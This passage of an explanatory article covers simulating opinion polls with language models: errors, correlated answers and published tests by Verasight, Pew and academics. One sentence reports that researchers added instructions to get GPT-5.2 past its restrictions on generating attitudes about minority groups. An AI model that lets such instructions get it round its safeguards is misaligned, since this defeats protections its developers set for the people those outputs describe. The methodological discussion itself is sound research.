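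Their comparison also made good use of random draws to estimate the error that a human poll of 1,000 people would have from sampling alone. They repeatedly drew 1,000 real participants from the survey records and measured how much each small poll differed from the full survey. A simulation whose error is no larger than this is doing as well as a new poll of 1,000 people could.

A survey of people uses chance to select whom to interview, while a simulated poll uses it only to draw each invented person's answer. Rothschild and colleagues prefer the term "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples" because the method is "not a sampling design". The survey firm Verian's guide, *What is “Synthetic Sample”*, warns that bootstrapping, which resamples one's own data to estimate its uncertainty, can test how stable a result is within the simulation but provides no link to the real population.

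Single-answer prompts make the false margin even narrower, because the answers vary too little, as Bisbee and colleagues found with ChatGPT.

### What to report instead

The researcher's choice of setup can change the result much more than the random seed does. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic detail, and whether the questions came together or one at a time. The results differed widely, and setups that matched people well on one measure often did badly on another. He then used 66 alternative setups to repeat Argyle and colleagues' study of associations between survey answers, and the correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. All of these setups were defensible, so a researcher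 who ran several could have chosen one that supported almost any conclusion about the method.

The choice of model also matters on familiar questions. In Verasight's first test, quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models' estimates of Trump's approval rating and the congressional vote were off by 4 to 23 points.

So the researcher should run the whole poll under every wording of the request, with at least two or three models, and publish each topline. These results are best compared using averaged probabilities rather than drawn ballots, because the averages vary less by chance. If the 1,000 personas are split at random among six wordings, the share of yes ballots drawn in each part will typically be off by nearly 4 points by chance, and the average probability of yes by a little over 1 point. Repeating an identical request is less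 useful. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, averaging two runs of the same model improved its estimates by only 1 to 3 percent.

Companies update their models without notice, so researchers need to check whether a model has changed over time. Rothschild and colleagues suggest rerunning a fixed set of test questions at intervals. If those answers change, a shift in the simulated poll may come from the model rather than the public. Hou and Wang recommend that researchers record the model's exact identifier, the date, the prompt, the settings and the rules for reading replies, and validate the method again whenever the model changes. Researchers who draw ballots should also record the random seed.

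For the phone ban, with invented figures for the other wordings and models, a note under the result might read:

> The simulated result was 50 percent yes. The yes share ranged from 47 to 53 percent across six wordings of the request. Two other models gave 44 and 57 percent. Drawing the ballots added random error of about 1.5 points. We give no margin of error because no members of the public answered the question.

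The true share may fall outside the range of 44 to 57 percent, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, when the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93 percent of the time. Three models that agree on 50 percent may therefore all be 6 points too high. The size of the shared error has to be estimated from people's answers to similar questions, and it can be expressed as the number of human answers the simulation is worth.

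## Ballots with more than one question

Suppose the Wisconsin poll also asks whether the state should pay for lockable pouches to hold students' phones, and 60 percent of people say yes to each question. If the same people want both the ban and the pouches, 60 percent say yes to both. A simulation that gives every persona a 0.6 probability of yes on each question, and draws the two answers separately, produces only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, who say yes to both.

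The error arises because the answers about the pouches and the ban are drawn independently for each persona. Differences between personas restore some of the connection between the answers. In the bottom row of this invented table, half the personas have a 0.9 probability of yes on both questions and the other half have 0.3.

| | Yes to both | Yes to one | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people who answer both questions alike | 60% | 0% | 40% |
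| Separate draws, every persona at 0.6 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Separate draws, half the personas at 0.9 and half at 0.3 | 45% | 30% | 25% |

All three rows have toplines of 60 percent yes on both questions, so nobody checking only the toplines would notice the difference.

Personas leave out most of what leads a person to answer the two questions alike. For example, two drivers with the same persona may differ in whether their children have had trouble with phones at school, which affects both answers. Hou and Wang point out that generating the answers separately sets the connection that the persona doesn't capture to zero. Most researchers have done so anyway, according to Kumagae and Kaneko. Using one random number for both of a persona's answers doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the overlap as large as the probabilities allow, whatever the real overlap is.

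Simulated answers can also be too strongly correlated. Bang and colleagues found that opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among their personas as among real people. Most of their models gave separate probabilities for each question, but party influenced every answer so heavily that opinions real partisans hold independently became correlated. The correlations were strongest for GPT-6.1-Sol, which answered all of a persona's questions in one reply. When the researchers instead drew each answer at random, using the real share of each party that gave it, the correlations were only about half as strong as among real people.

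### How far the toplines limit a combination

If a share p of people say yes to one question and a share q to another, the share who say yes to both has fixed limits:

- lowest possible overlap = p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative
- highest possible overlap = the smaller of p and q

If 60 percent of ballots answer yes to each of two questions, the share answering yes to both can be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. This range is narrow only when at least one of the shares is close to 0 or 100 percent. If 95 percent answer yes to one question and 90 percent to the other, between 85 and 90 percent answer yes to both.

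Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, use an example to show how little toplines reveal about the way people combine their answers. In one population, half the people answer yes to both questions and half answer no to both. In another, half answer yes then no, and half answer no then yes. Every topline is 50 percent, but no pair of answers occurs in both populations.

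### Connecting a persona's answers

The simplest way to connect the answers is to put all the questions in one request and have the model answer them in turn, so that later answers can depend on earlier ones. *SCBO* (2026) describes a version that groups similar questions and orders them so that earlier answers inform later ones. This version was generally more accurate than asking one question per prompt and used less than half as many tokens. However, the model again picks single answers, which vary too little.

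A researcher can keep the probabilities by asking how many of 100 such people would give each combination of answers. With yes, no and don't know as the options, this takes nine numbers for two questions and 59,049 for ten. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, an audit of synthetic respondents on workplace questionnaires, suggest testing such requests for pairs of questions. Sending a decision model several questions in one request doesn't make its answers depend on each other. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė split one such model's 68 questions over three requests, 98 percent of its answers stayed the same.

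Another approach is to feed each drawn answer back into the persona:

1. Get the probabilities for the phone ban and draw an answer.
2. Add that answer to the persona as something the person has said.
3. Get the probabilities for the pouches from the longer persona and draw again.
4. Continue in the same way through the questionnaire.

Suppose 60 percent say yes to the ban and 40 percent say no, and the probability of a yes on the pouches is 0.9 after a yes on the ban and 0.15 after a no. Then 54 percent say yes to both, and the topline for the pouches is still 60 percent. The method needs more requests, because each persona text splits into three versions after the first question and nine after the second.

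Kumagae and Kaneko's models worked this way, with up to three earlier answers in each prompt. Their score compares how far the hardest-to-match real people are from the nearest synthetic respondent with how far they are from the nearest other real person. A score of 1 is as good as a second human sample. On the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, the six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer separately from the real shares did better, at 1.16, even though it ignores connections between answers, but it had the advantage of correct shares. Giving the models all the earlier answers helped in every case, but only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and survey clearly beat the separate draws. None beat a copula, a statistical model fitted to the real answers that reproduces how pairs of answers move together.

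### Training on whole respondents

Huang and colleagues' method, FullRespondent-LLM, uses real questionnaires to train two copies of a language model. One copy trains on a single question at a time and learns how often people of each background choose each answer. The other trains on complete questionnaires, with the questions in random order, and learns to predict each answer from the person's earlier ones. This second copy then generates 16 complete candidate questionnaires for each synthetic respondent.

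The last step adjusts how often each candidate appears in the final sample so that the answer shares for each question match the single-question copy's estimates. This is raking, applied to answers instead of demographic traits. In the invented example below, 70 percent of the candidates have a yes on the ban and 60 percent have a yes on the pouches, and the target for both is 60 percent.

| Ban, pouches | Candidates | Weight | Final sample |
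|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 50 | 0.90 | 45 |
| Yes, no | 20 | 0.75 | 15 |
| No, yes | 10 | 1.50 | 15 |
| No, no | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |

The weights change the toplines but not the strength of the connection. One measure of that strength is the odds ratio, the product of the two matching rows divided by the product of the two mixed rows. It is 5 both before the reweighting (50 × 20 / (20 × 10)) and after it (45 × 25 / (15 × 15)). A value of 1 would mean no connection.

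Huang and colleagues tested the method on values questions from the European Social Survey and on an international survey of teachers. They used two small models and held out some topics, some countries, or both. In all 12 tests, the method had the lowest error on combinations of answers. The table shows the results for new topics in the European survey with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, where 0 is a perfect match.

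| Training | Error in single-question shares | Error in combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Questions in sequence, with earlier answers | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| FullRespondent-LLM | 0.024 | 0.021 |

In this test, training on questions in sequence produced worse combinations of answers than training on single questions, because the shares for individual questions had drifted. FullRespondent-LLM still worked after training on only 1,000 people. In a trial that used the simulated answers to choose a product's price and stock, it earned the highest profit, but its lead over sequential training could be due to chance. Its main limitation for pollsters is that it needs complete questionnaires from real people on related questions, which may not exist for a new issue.

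### Credit-card debt and car loans

*Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tests whether Jev's probabilities produce realistic combinations of answers. Wu and Xiao, of the University of Osaka, used 20 two-answer questions from five Pew panel surveys conducted between 2017 and 2021. The same participants had answered several of the questions, so the real combinations were known. The researchers asked Jev to predict the recorded answer of a randomly selected participant. They averaged three replies to each request, then multiplied the averaged probabilities to calculate how likely each combination was, which avoids the noise of drawing ballots.

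Some of the shares were already wrong for single questions:

| Question | Pew participants | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Has a retirement account | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Has medical debt | 30.0% | 32.0% |
| Public education will improve by 2050 | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Country will be more politically divided by 2050 | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Men and women have similar approaches to parenting | 33.5% | 57.0% |
| Men and women are good at similar things at work | 63.3% | 61.3% |

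Adding a participant's real answer to a related question often helped. In four pairs of questions, it cut the share of simulated people with the wrong combination of answers from 8–23 percent to 4–12 percent. But Jev sometimes gave the extra answer far too much weight. Among men who described themselves as having traditional values, it predicted that 16 percent would say men and women are good at similar things at work, when the real figure was 56 percent. Its overall prediction for that question was within 2 points of the real figure. Other connections between answers were too weak, so adjusting every connection by the same amount can't fix them all.

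Wu and Xiao then simulated answers about credit-card debt and a car loan, given whether the person owned investments. They tried drawing the two answers separately, and also tried giving the model the credit-card answer before asking about the car loan.

| | Credit-card debt | Car loan | Both | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew participants | 52.1% | 40.6% | 28.0% | 3.28 |
| Jev, separate answers | 43.7% | 38.1% | 16.9% | 1.04 |
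| Jev, credit-card answer fed back | 43.7% | 30.6% | 16.1% | 1.69 |

Feeding the earlier answer back to the model strengthened the association between the two debts but lowered the car-loan share by 7.5 points, so the simulated share of households with both fell. The average error over all combinations of answers fell slightly, from 15.3 to 13.5 percent, but a lender counting households with both debts would still have missed more than two fifths of them. Getting the overall share for each debt right wouldn't have been enough either, since those shares allow any overlap from 0 to 40.6 percent.

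### Reversing the order of the questions

A researcher can detect some of these faults without human data. In any population, the share who say yes to both questions is the same whether one starts with the question about the ban or the one about the pouches. The model should therefore give each combination of answers the same probability when the order of the questions is reversed.

Suppose that asking about the ban first gives 54 percent yes to both, as above. If the pouches come first, the model gives a probability of 0.6 for yes on the pouches and, after that yes, 0.7 for yes on the ban, so 42 percent say yes to both. The results are 12 points apart, so at least one is wrong by 6 points or more. In general, if two simulated populations differ in a share D of their members, at least one differs from the real population in a share of D/2 or more.

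Wu and Xiao reversed the order in two sets of questions. This changed 8.8 percent of the simulated population in the debt example, so at least one of the two versions must have been off by 4.4 percent or more. In a set about race relations it changed 11.9 percent, so at least one version must have been off by 6.0 percent or more. Variation between Jev's replies doesn't explain these changes, which were at least 6.5 percent for debt and 8.6 percent for race relations for every selection of replies.

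The check can't show which order is better, and passing it doesn't prove accuracy. Separate draws always pass because order makes no difference to them, but on the race questions they put 23.1 percent of people in the wrong combination of answers. People's answers can also change with question order, so a request should include the order the human panel saw. Wu and Xiao chose the questions and tested only one version of Jev, so their results show that such errors occur but not how often.

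### Psychological scales

Connections between answers matter most in psychological scales, where researchers add up the answers to many related statements to measure one trait. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 14 decision models and 47 ordinary language models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and 68 statements about work. They compared the results with the answers of 263 real employees, including those 100. In this table, a value of 1 means a perfect match.

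| Source of answers | Match on single statements | Match on correlations |
|---|---|---|
| The same 100 employees | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Copula fitted to 163 other employees | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Separate draws from the real shares | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Jev, most probable answer | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Jev, answers drawn from its probabilities | 0.91 | 0.35 |

Drawing answers improved the match on single statements but weakened the match on correlations for all 14 decision models, so this method suits a topline better than a scale. Among the ordinary language models, which wrote all 68 answers in one reply, 33 reproduced the pattern of correlations better than any decision model. But they usually made the correlations too strong, typically averaging 0.36 compared with 0.22 among real employees. With 163 real questionnaires, a copula, which is a simple statistical model, did as well as the best language models,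 though the sample was small and from one country.

Another option is to give each synthetic respondent hidden trait scores that influence every answer. In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) used questionnaires from 15,775 people to train small models to answer personality questions from five such scores. They drew each answer separately, but the shared scores linked the answers. On questions left out of the training, the answers grouped into the five traits much as people's do, with a similarity of about 0.85 out of 1, roughly double the figure for personas described in words. The test was somewhat easier because the scores came from the same questionnaire, including the left-out questions.

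A model that estimates the shares on each question more accurately can still be less accurate about the correlations between questions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) used 193 World Values Survey questions to compare a model trained on posts from particular groups with a model given personas. The trained model had more accurate shares, but the model given personas had slightly more accurate correlations, and neither matched the correlations in people's answers. According to *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), attitudes and behavior are also more closely linked in language models' simulations than in human data.

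### Which polls need accurate combinations

Toplines, breakdowns by a trait in the persona, and the average number of yes answers don't depend on combinations of answers. The average is the sum of the yes shares, and it is 1.2 per person in every row of this section's first table.

Combinations of answers matter whenever a result depends on two answers from the same person. If a pollster asks only supporters of the ban about the pouches, the three rows of that table give 100, 60 and 75 percent yes. The same problem affects scales built from several answers, any grouping of people by their answers, and likely-voter polls, which count only the choices of people who say they will vote. Suchecki and Florès found that real people's answers to 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, while the models' answers varied along about five. They consider synthetic respondents suitable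 for pretesting questionnaires and comparing broad segments of the population, but not for studying differences within a segment.

An older human survey that includes both questions is the best source for how their answers are related. The researcher can take its table of combinations and rake it to the simulated toplines, with the same arithmetic as in the FullRespondent-LLM example. Without such a survey, the researcher should feed the answers back in both orders and publish both results, along with the limits that the toplines set. For the ban and the pouches, the researcher would report that 42 to 54 percent want both, depending on the order of the questions, and that the toplines alone allow anything from 20 to 60 percent.

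## How simulated polls compare with human polls on opinion questions

Researchers usually test a simulated poll by putting the same question to a human panel and to synthetic respondents with the same mix of traits, then comparing the overall percentages. In most published tests, the model picked a single answer for each persona. Answers picked this way vary too little, so the errors in those tests are a poor guide to the errors of a poll that draws its ballots from answer probabilities. The few tests that used probabilities found smaller errors, but on most questions they were still several times the error expected from a new human poll of 1,000 people.

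Some of the organizations that test simulated polls have a stake in the result. Verasight, which has published the most detailed series of tests, sells surveys of people, and Pew maintains a human panel. Academics with no panel to sell have found many of the same faults in simulated polls.

### Verasight's tests with single answers

Verasight's first test, in 2025, covered three questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picked one answer for each of 1,500 personas copied from the company's panel. The simulation missed Trump's approval rating by about 4 points, only a little worse than a second human survey might do. It did worse on a question about whether to limit local zoning rules to allow more homes or leave the rules alone. It put the wrong side in the lead, gave both sides too large a share, and produced almost no don't-knows.

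The small error on Trump's approval was partly luck, because larger errors cancelled out. In a June 2026 retrospective on the test, Morris and colleagues reported that the model classified about 20 percent of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving. Errors among Black and Hispanic respondents averaged roughly 15 points, and in the smallest groups they reached 30. A sample of 1,500 would include about 180 Black adults, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. Sampling error in the human poll therefore can't explain a 15-point error, though it may explain part of the 30-point errors in groups of a few dozen.

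In January 2026, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reported a broader test. Pollsters and market researchers sent in the questions, so Verasight couldn't pick ones the model would answer badly. Verasight surveyed 2,000 American adults, and GPT-5.2 picked one answer per persona. The average error over 52 questions with 305 answer options was 14.5 points, with 12.1 for politics and 23.4 for health care.

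GPT-5.2 was most accurate on questions where party predicts the answer. Its average error was 2.5 points on restricting Black Lives Matter protests and 3.4 on whether capitalism works for the average American. It came within 3.8 points on interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park. There can be few if any published polls about the park, so the model probably inferred the answers from the party and 2024 vote in the personas.

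The model did worst on questions about personal experience. The error was 30 points on whether people had received inadequate medical care and 33 on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones. Two people with the same persona may have had very different doctors, and the persona doesn't include that difference.

Simulated polls did so badly on questions that let people select several options that Morris and Leff left those questions out of the average. GPT-5.2 never selected 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40 percent of people chose.

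### Verasight's test with probabilities

For the June 2026 test, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest simulation they could. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records, which supplied age, sex, race, education, income and place of residence. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews then assigned each person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a main source of news. Given each persona, GPT-5.4 returned a probability for every answer option on 16 questions. The Verasight interviews also supplied the human percentages for the comparison. Buying those interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000, so this kind of simulation is cheap only for someone who already has them.

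The average error was 6.6 points, but it varied greatly between questions:

| Question | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for high-skilled workers | 4.1 |
| Whether the Iran operation is a good use of tax money | 4.6 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
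| Considering a candidate from a new party | 10.1 |
| Trade-off in the federal budget | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The errors in the top two rows are close to those of a human poll, since a random sample of 1,000 people is typically about 1.3 points off on an evenly split question. This is an achievement, but the two numbers being estimated are readily available because pollsters publish them often.

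The overall error is less than half the January figure. Using probabilities may explain only part of the drop, because the model, the personas and the questions also changed.

The test also doesn't show that a model can estimate how many people are undecided, because the prompt told GPT-5.4 to expect 2 to 5 percent don't knows on familiar questions and 18 to 35 percent on obscure policies. Those ranges came from the researchers' own knowledge of surveys. A pollster could sensibly put such ranges in a prompt, but should report them as assumptions.

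Errors by party affiliation were larger than the topline error, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulated Democrats and Republicans were too similar, with both pulled toward an even split. Groups defined by race, age or education didn't show this pull, and their errors were mostly between 7 and 10 points.

The way the personas were built may be the cause. Each persona's race, age and education all came from one real person's census record, but a separate model estimated each political trait. Because they were estimated separately, a persona's party, ideology and vote may fit together less well than a real person's do. If so, some simulated Democrats will have Trump voters' opinions, and the party's average will drift toward the middle. This would explain why the trouble appears by party and not by race.

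Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 of the 6.6 points to the assigned traits and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. That split is doubtful because the 3.6 points measure how far the assigned parties, ideologies and votes missed the real totals, and an error in a trait doesn't produce an equal error in the answers.

### Changing only the request

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested the effect of probabilities alone. Four models simulated the same respondents twice, once prompted to give a single answer and once to state a probability distribution over the answers. The questions were 10 from the General Social Survey (GSS) and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS), which covered 63 countries.

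The table compares the models' overall shares with people's using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

| Model | GSS, single answers | GSS, probabilities | WVS, single answers | WVS, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
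| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

Probabilities did better in all eight comparisons, usually by a wide margin. This is the best evidence that many published failures come from the single-answer prompt rather than from what the model has learned about the public.

Chen and colleagues describe the best GSS results as essentially the human distribution, which is too generous for a pollster's purposes. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap between the simulated and human shares, so a small divergence can correspond to a sizable error. On a yes/no question that splits people evenly, a simulated share 12 points off gives a divergence of only about 0.01, and one 31 points off gives about 0.08.

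The smaller models also often failed to return usable probabilities. On the WVS, 85 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's distributions and 40 percent of Haiku's were invalid. A limit of 100 tokens per reply may have caused some of these failures, because many WVS questions have ten-point scales and the limit left little room for ten labeled probabilities. Probabilities for yes, no and don't know would fit easily within it.

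With either request, the models were poor at guessing an individual's answers. On the GSS, the best model was right 58.9 percent of the time, matching a table of each demographic group's most common answer. A simple statistical model trained on the same traits reached 62.2 percent. On the WVS, every model trailed the table by at least 11 points. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a similar failure for digital twins. A topline doesn't require correct guesses about individuals, and someone polling on a new question has no such table. But these results undercut products that promise to predict what a named customer thinks.

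### Asking for a group's answers directly

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, had 45 models state the distribution of answers for a whole group, with no personas and no ballots. Their 20 datasets include opinion surveys from several continents, but also moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests. The score compares a model's error with the error of giving every option an equal share:

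score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of equal shares)

The error is again the share of answers that would have to change to match the human poll, and the denominator is an average over the dataset. Suppose people divide 60 percent yes, 30 percent no and 10 percent don't know. Equal shares would misplace about 27 percent of answers. A model with a score of 40 would misplace about 16 percent, and one with a score of 67 about 9 percent.

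The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall. It scored 67 on Pew's questions to Americans but 5.5 on choices between gambles. Ten models scored below zero, which means they did worse than a guess of equal shares for every answer.

These models are now old, and newer ones probably score higher. Scores rose with model size and, across eight models, correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning.

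More reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly when it could reason at length before answering. Morris and colleagues did cut their error by more than a point with step-by-step instructions, but these took the model through the persona's party, ideology and past vote in turn. A request about a whole group has no similar steps to work through.

### Pew's verdict, and whether newer models help

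On 30 September 2026 Pew published its own test, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used digital twins to test whether AI-generated data could reproduce the results of high-quality polls, and concluded that it does a poor job of estimating the public mood. They also examined timely questions separately, and the effect of changing the AI model. The twins exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Single-answer prompts typically produce this near-unanimity, which would be a serious fault in a poll even if the leading answer were correct.

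Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) reach a slightly more favorable conclusion. In their tests, the models did better than random guessing, but the errors on individual respondents and topline results were probably too large for marketers or public officials to accept.

Newer models are not reliably more accurate. Verasight tested five OpenAI models in 2025 and got the best results from GPT-4o-mini, while the later GPT-5 and o3 did worse. In June 2026, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version were about equally accurate, and combining a GPT model with a Claude model left the average error unchanged, which also suggests that models share many of their mistakes.

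### Too little disagreement within groups

Synthetic respondents with the same traits agree where real people with those traits disagree, mainly because the model is asked for one answer. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, changing only the request moved the shares of each answer much closer to people's, which directly supports this explanation.

The loss of variety also occurs outside political polls. Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) surveyed 420 programmers and developers in Silicon Valley and had five AI systems simulate the survey. The simulated answers were plausible but tended to be uniform.

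Training may contribute too. A base model has only learned to predict text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to follow requests and give replies that people rate highly. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, and lowered it where opinion was most divided. On a yes/no question, tuning would lower the score when opinion is more evenly split than roughly 76 to 24, as it is on many of the questions worth polling.

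Hu and colleagues' explanation is that predicting text rewards a model for covering everything people might write, while tuning rewards it for finding one good reply. They estimate that narrower answers lowered the tuned models' scores by 1.7 points on average, and that better instruction-following and similar direct benefits raised them by 6.5.

The base models' answers were read from token probabilities, while the tuned models wrote out a distribution, so some of the difference between them may come from the method of asking. A tuned model is still the better choice for a pollster, since the large ones scored higher overall.

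### Exaggerated differences between groups

Asking for probabilities improves simulated differences between groups much less. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers a trait explains, from 0 percent if it doesn't help predict the answer to 100 percent if it fully determines it. Political leaning explains about 10 percent of the real variation in Americans' views on gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the real figure is about 1.5 percent, and the models' figure was as high as 67 percent. In each of seven political categories, between 13 and 24 percent of Americans have a great deal of confidence in banks, but a simulation would suggest that opinion splits along political lines.

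With single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between the highest and lowest group on the General Social Survey (GSS) was 2.3 times the real one, so a real difference of 10 points would look like 23. In half of the GSS comparisons, the simulated poll also showed the wrong group as most in favor. These errors matter most to people who use polls to choose an audience.

Some of this excess is probably noise. The human figures come from the whole survey, but the models answered for only about 100 respondents per question, and small groups differ by chance. With 100 people in seven categories, a trait that has no effect will appear to explain about 6 percent of the variation. On the GSS, the models' typical excess over people was 3 to 10 points, so chance could account for much of it, but not for the figures on banks and gender roles.

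Chen and colleagues suggest that the models give the typical answer for each profile, which is too crude to predict individuals and too rigid to describe groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the more capable model, exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on both surveys and with both kinds of request. Asking Sonnet for probabilities left its exaggeration about the same on the WVS and made it slightly larger on the GSS.

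A better topline doesn't mean better breakdowns. In Verasight's June test, the error ran the other way, and the simulated parties looked too similar. A pollster who wants to publish breakdowns needs human answers from each group to find out which way the simulation errs.

### Minorities, Republicans and poorer countries

Simulations tend to do worst for people who differ from the typical author of the training text. Verasight's first test had 15-point errors for Black and Hispanic respondents, and Pew found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Hu and colleagues found that scores fell when they asked about a specific group instead of the whole population, by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5.0 for politics and 9.9 for religious practice. They had picked the questions on which groups differ most, so a typical poll would show smaller drops.

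Missing text is only one possible cause. Developers also train models to avoid offensive generalizations about minorities, and simulating a poll requires generalizing. Morris and Leff had to add instructions to get GPT-5.2 past its restrictions on generating attitudes for minority groups. Training on human feedback may also have shifted political answers. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a summary of research in this field, a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues found that this training made models' opinions less like the public's. That study is old, but the best model in Verasight's 2025 test overstated disapproval of Trump, as FlowingData notes, which is consistent with the finding.

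Asking the model for probabilities seems to improve its estimates for racial minorities more than its estimates for party groups. In Verasight's June test, errors by race averaged about 7.5 points, roughly half the 2025 figure for Black and Hispanic respondents, though the questions and the model were different.

The evidence is mixed on whether models simulate poorer countries worse, as one would expect given that they are trained on less text from those countries. In *SimBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on the American questions, 48 on a survey of African countries, 45 on the European Social Survey and 20 on a survey of Latin America. It clearly did better on the United States, but it did no worse on Africa than on Europe. The scores aren't fully comparable, because when people's answers are spread evenly over the options, equal shares are already a good guess and even a modest error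 gives a low score.

Chen and colleagues' models also did worse on the World Values Survey than on the American survey. But most World Values Survey questions have ten-point scales, which are harder to match than a choice between two or three answers. Neither study isolates the effect of a country's income. A pollster working outside the United States should expect larger errors and shouldn't assume that a rich country will be an exception.

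### Recent events

A model can't have learned how people reacted to something that happened after its training ended. The worst result in Verasight's June test, an error of 12.8 points, fits this. It came from a question that described the US airstrikes in Venezuela on 3 January and the capture of President Nicolás Maduro, and asked people how much they had heard about them. GPT-5.4 had no record of these events.

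Outdated information explains only some of the large errors, however. Americans have debated statehood for Washington, DC for decades, yet that question had an error of 8.8 points. The question about the military operation in Iran concerned a current event but had an error of only 4.6 points, probably because party loyalty shapes the answer. New events seem to increase the error most when party is a weak predictor of the answer.

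Morris and colleagues tried to improve their simulated polls by adding a news summary to the prompt, but the results got worse on most questions. The personas' answers converged on the national picture in the summary, which erased the differences between them.

It worked better to have the model research the topic and estimate the national percentages directly, and then to move the simulated total halfway to that estimate. This adjustment shifted every persona's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by the same amount. For example, two personas with yes probabilities of 0.80 and 0.40 average 0.60. If the researched estimate is 0.50, the target is 0.55, and the shift changes the two probabilities to about 0.76 and 0.34, so the personas still differ.

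Letting the model do research helped especially on hard questions about recent events. But the new information comes from whatever the model found, which may include human polls on the same subject. Anyone who publishes a figure produced this way should explain that the personas supplied only part of it.

### When models predict the effects of a message

The most encouraging results come from other tasks. *AI-generated survey data* lists a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who simulated 1,052 real people with GPT-4o. On the General Social Survey, the simulations reached a normalized accuracy of 0.85, meaning they matched people's answers 85 percent as well as those people matched their own answers when they retook the survey. The researchers had interviewed each person at length, so they had far more information than a pollster has about most respondents.

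A simulation can predict most individuals' answers correctly and still get the topline wrong. Suppose it gets 85 out of 100 people right on a yes/no question. If the 15 mistakes split almost evenly between false yeses and false noes, the simulated share of yeses will be within a point of the truth. If all 15 are false yeses, it will be 15 points too high.

The other favorable evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show random halves of a sample different messages or wordings and measure how the answers change. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 such experiments on national samples of Americans. The predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the accuracy didn't come just from memorized results.

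That correlation is impressive, but it only shows that the model ranks the effects correctly and keeps them in proportion. The predicted effects can still be too large, and *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* cites earlier work in which language models overestimated the effects of experiments. An effect is also a difference between two shares, so an error that shifts both shares by the same amount cancels out. The invented example below shows how inaccurate a simulated poll can be even when the correlation is perfect.

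| Version of the question on phones | People, yes | Simulation, yes | Effect on people | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 62% | | |
| Mentions distraction in class | 54% | 70% | +4 | +8 |
| Mentions the cost to schools | 48% | 58% | −2 | −4 |
| Mentions emergencies | 44% | 50% | −6 | −12 |

The simulated effects are exactly twice the real ones, so their correlation is 1. A campaign could therefore use the simulation to identify the strongest argument for a ban. But the simulated shares are 6 to 16 points too high, and the simulation shows an even split where more people oppose the ban than support it. Halving the effects would correct their size but leave every simulated share 12 points too high.

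In tests against real toplines, the same kind of model that predicts experiments well missed on DC statehood by 8.8 points. A pollster can reasonably use simulated ballots to choose which of ten wordings or messages to test on people. But good predictions of experiments are very weak evidence that a simulation can estimate the share of the public that supports a policy. The relevant test is how far the simulation missed on similar questions that people have already answered.

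## How simulated polls compare with real votes

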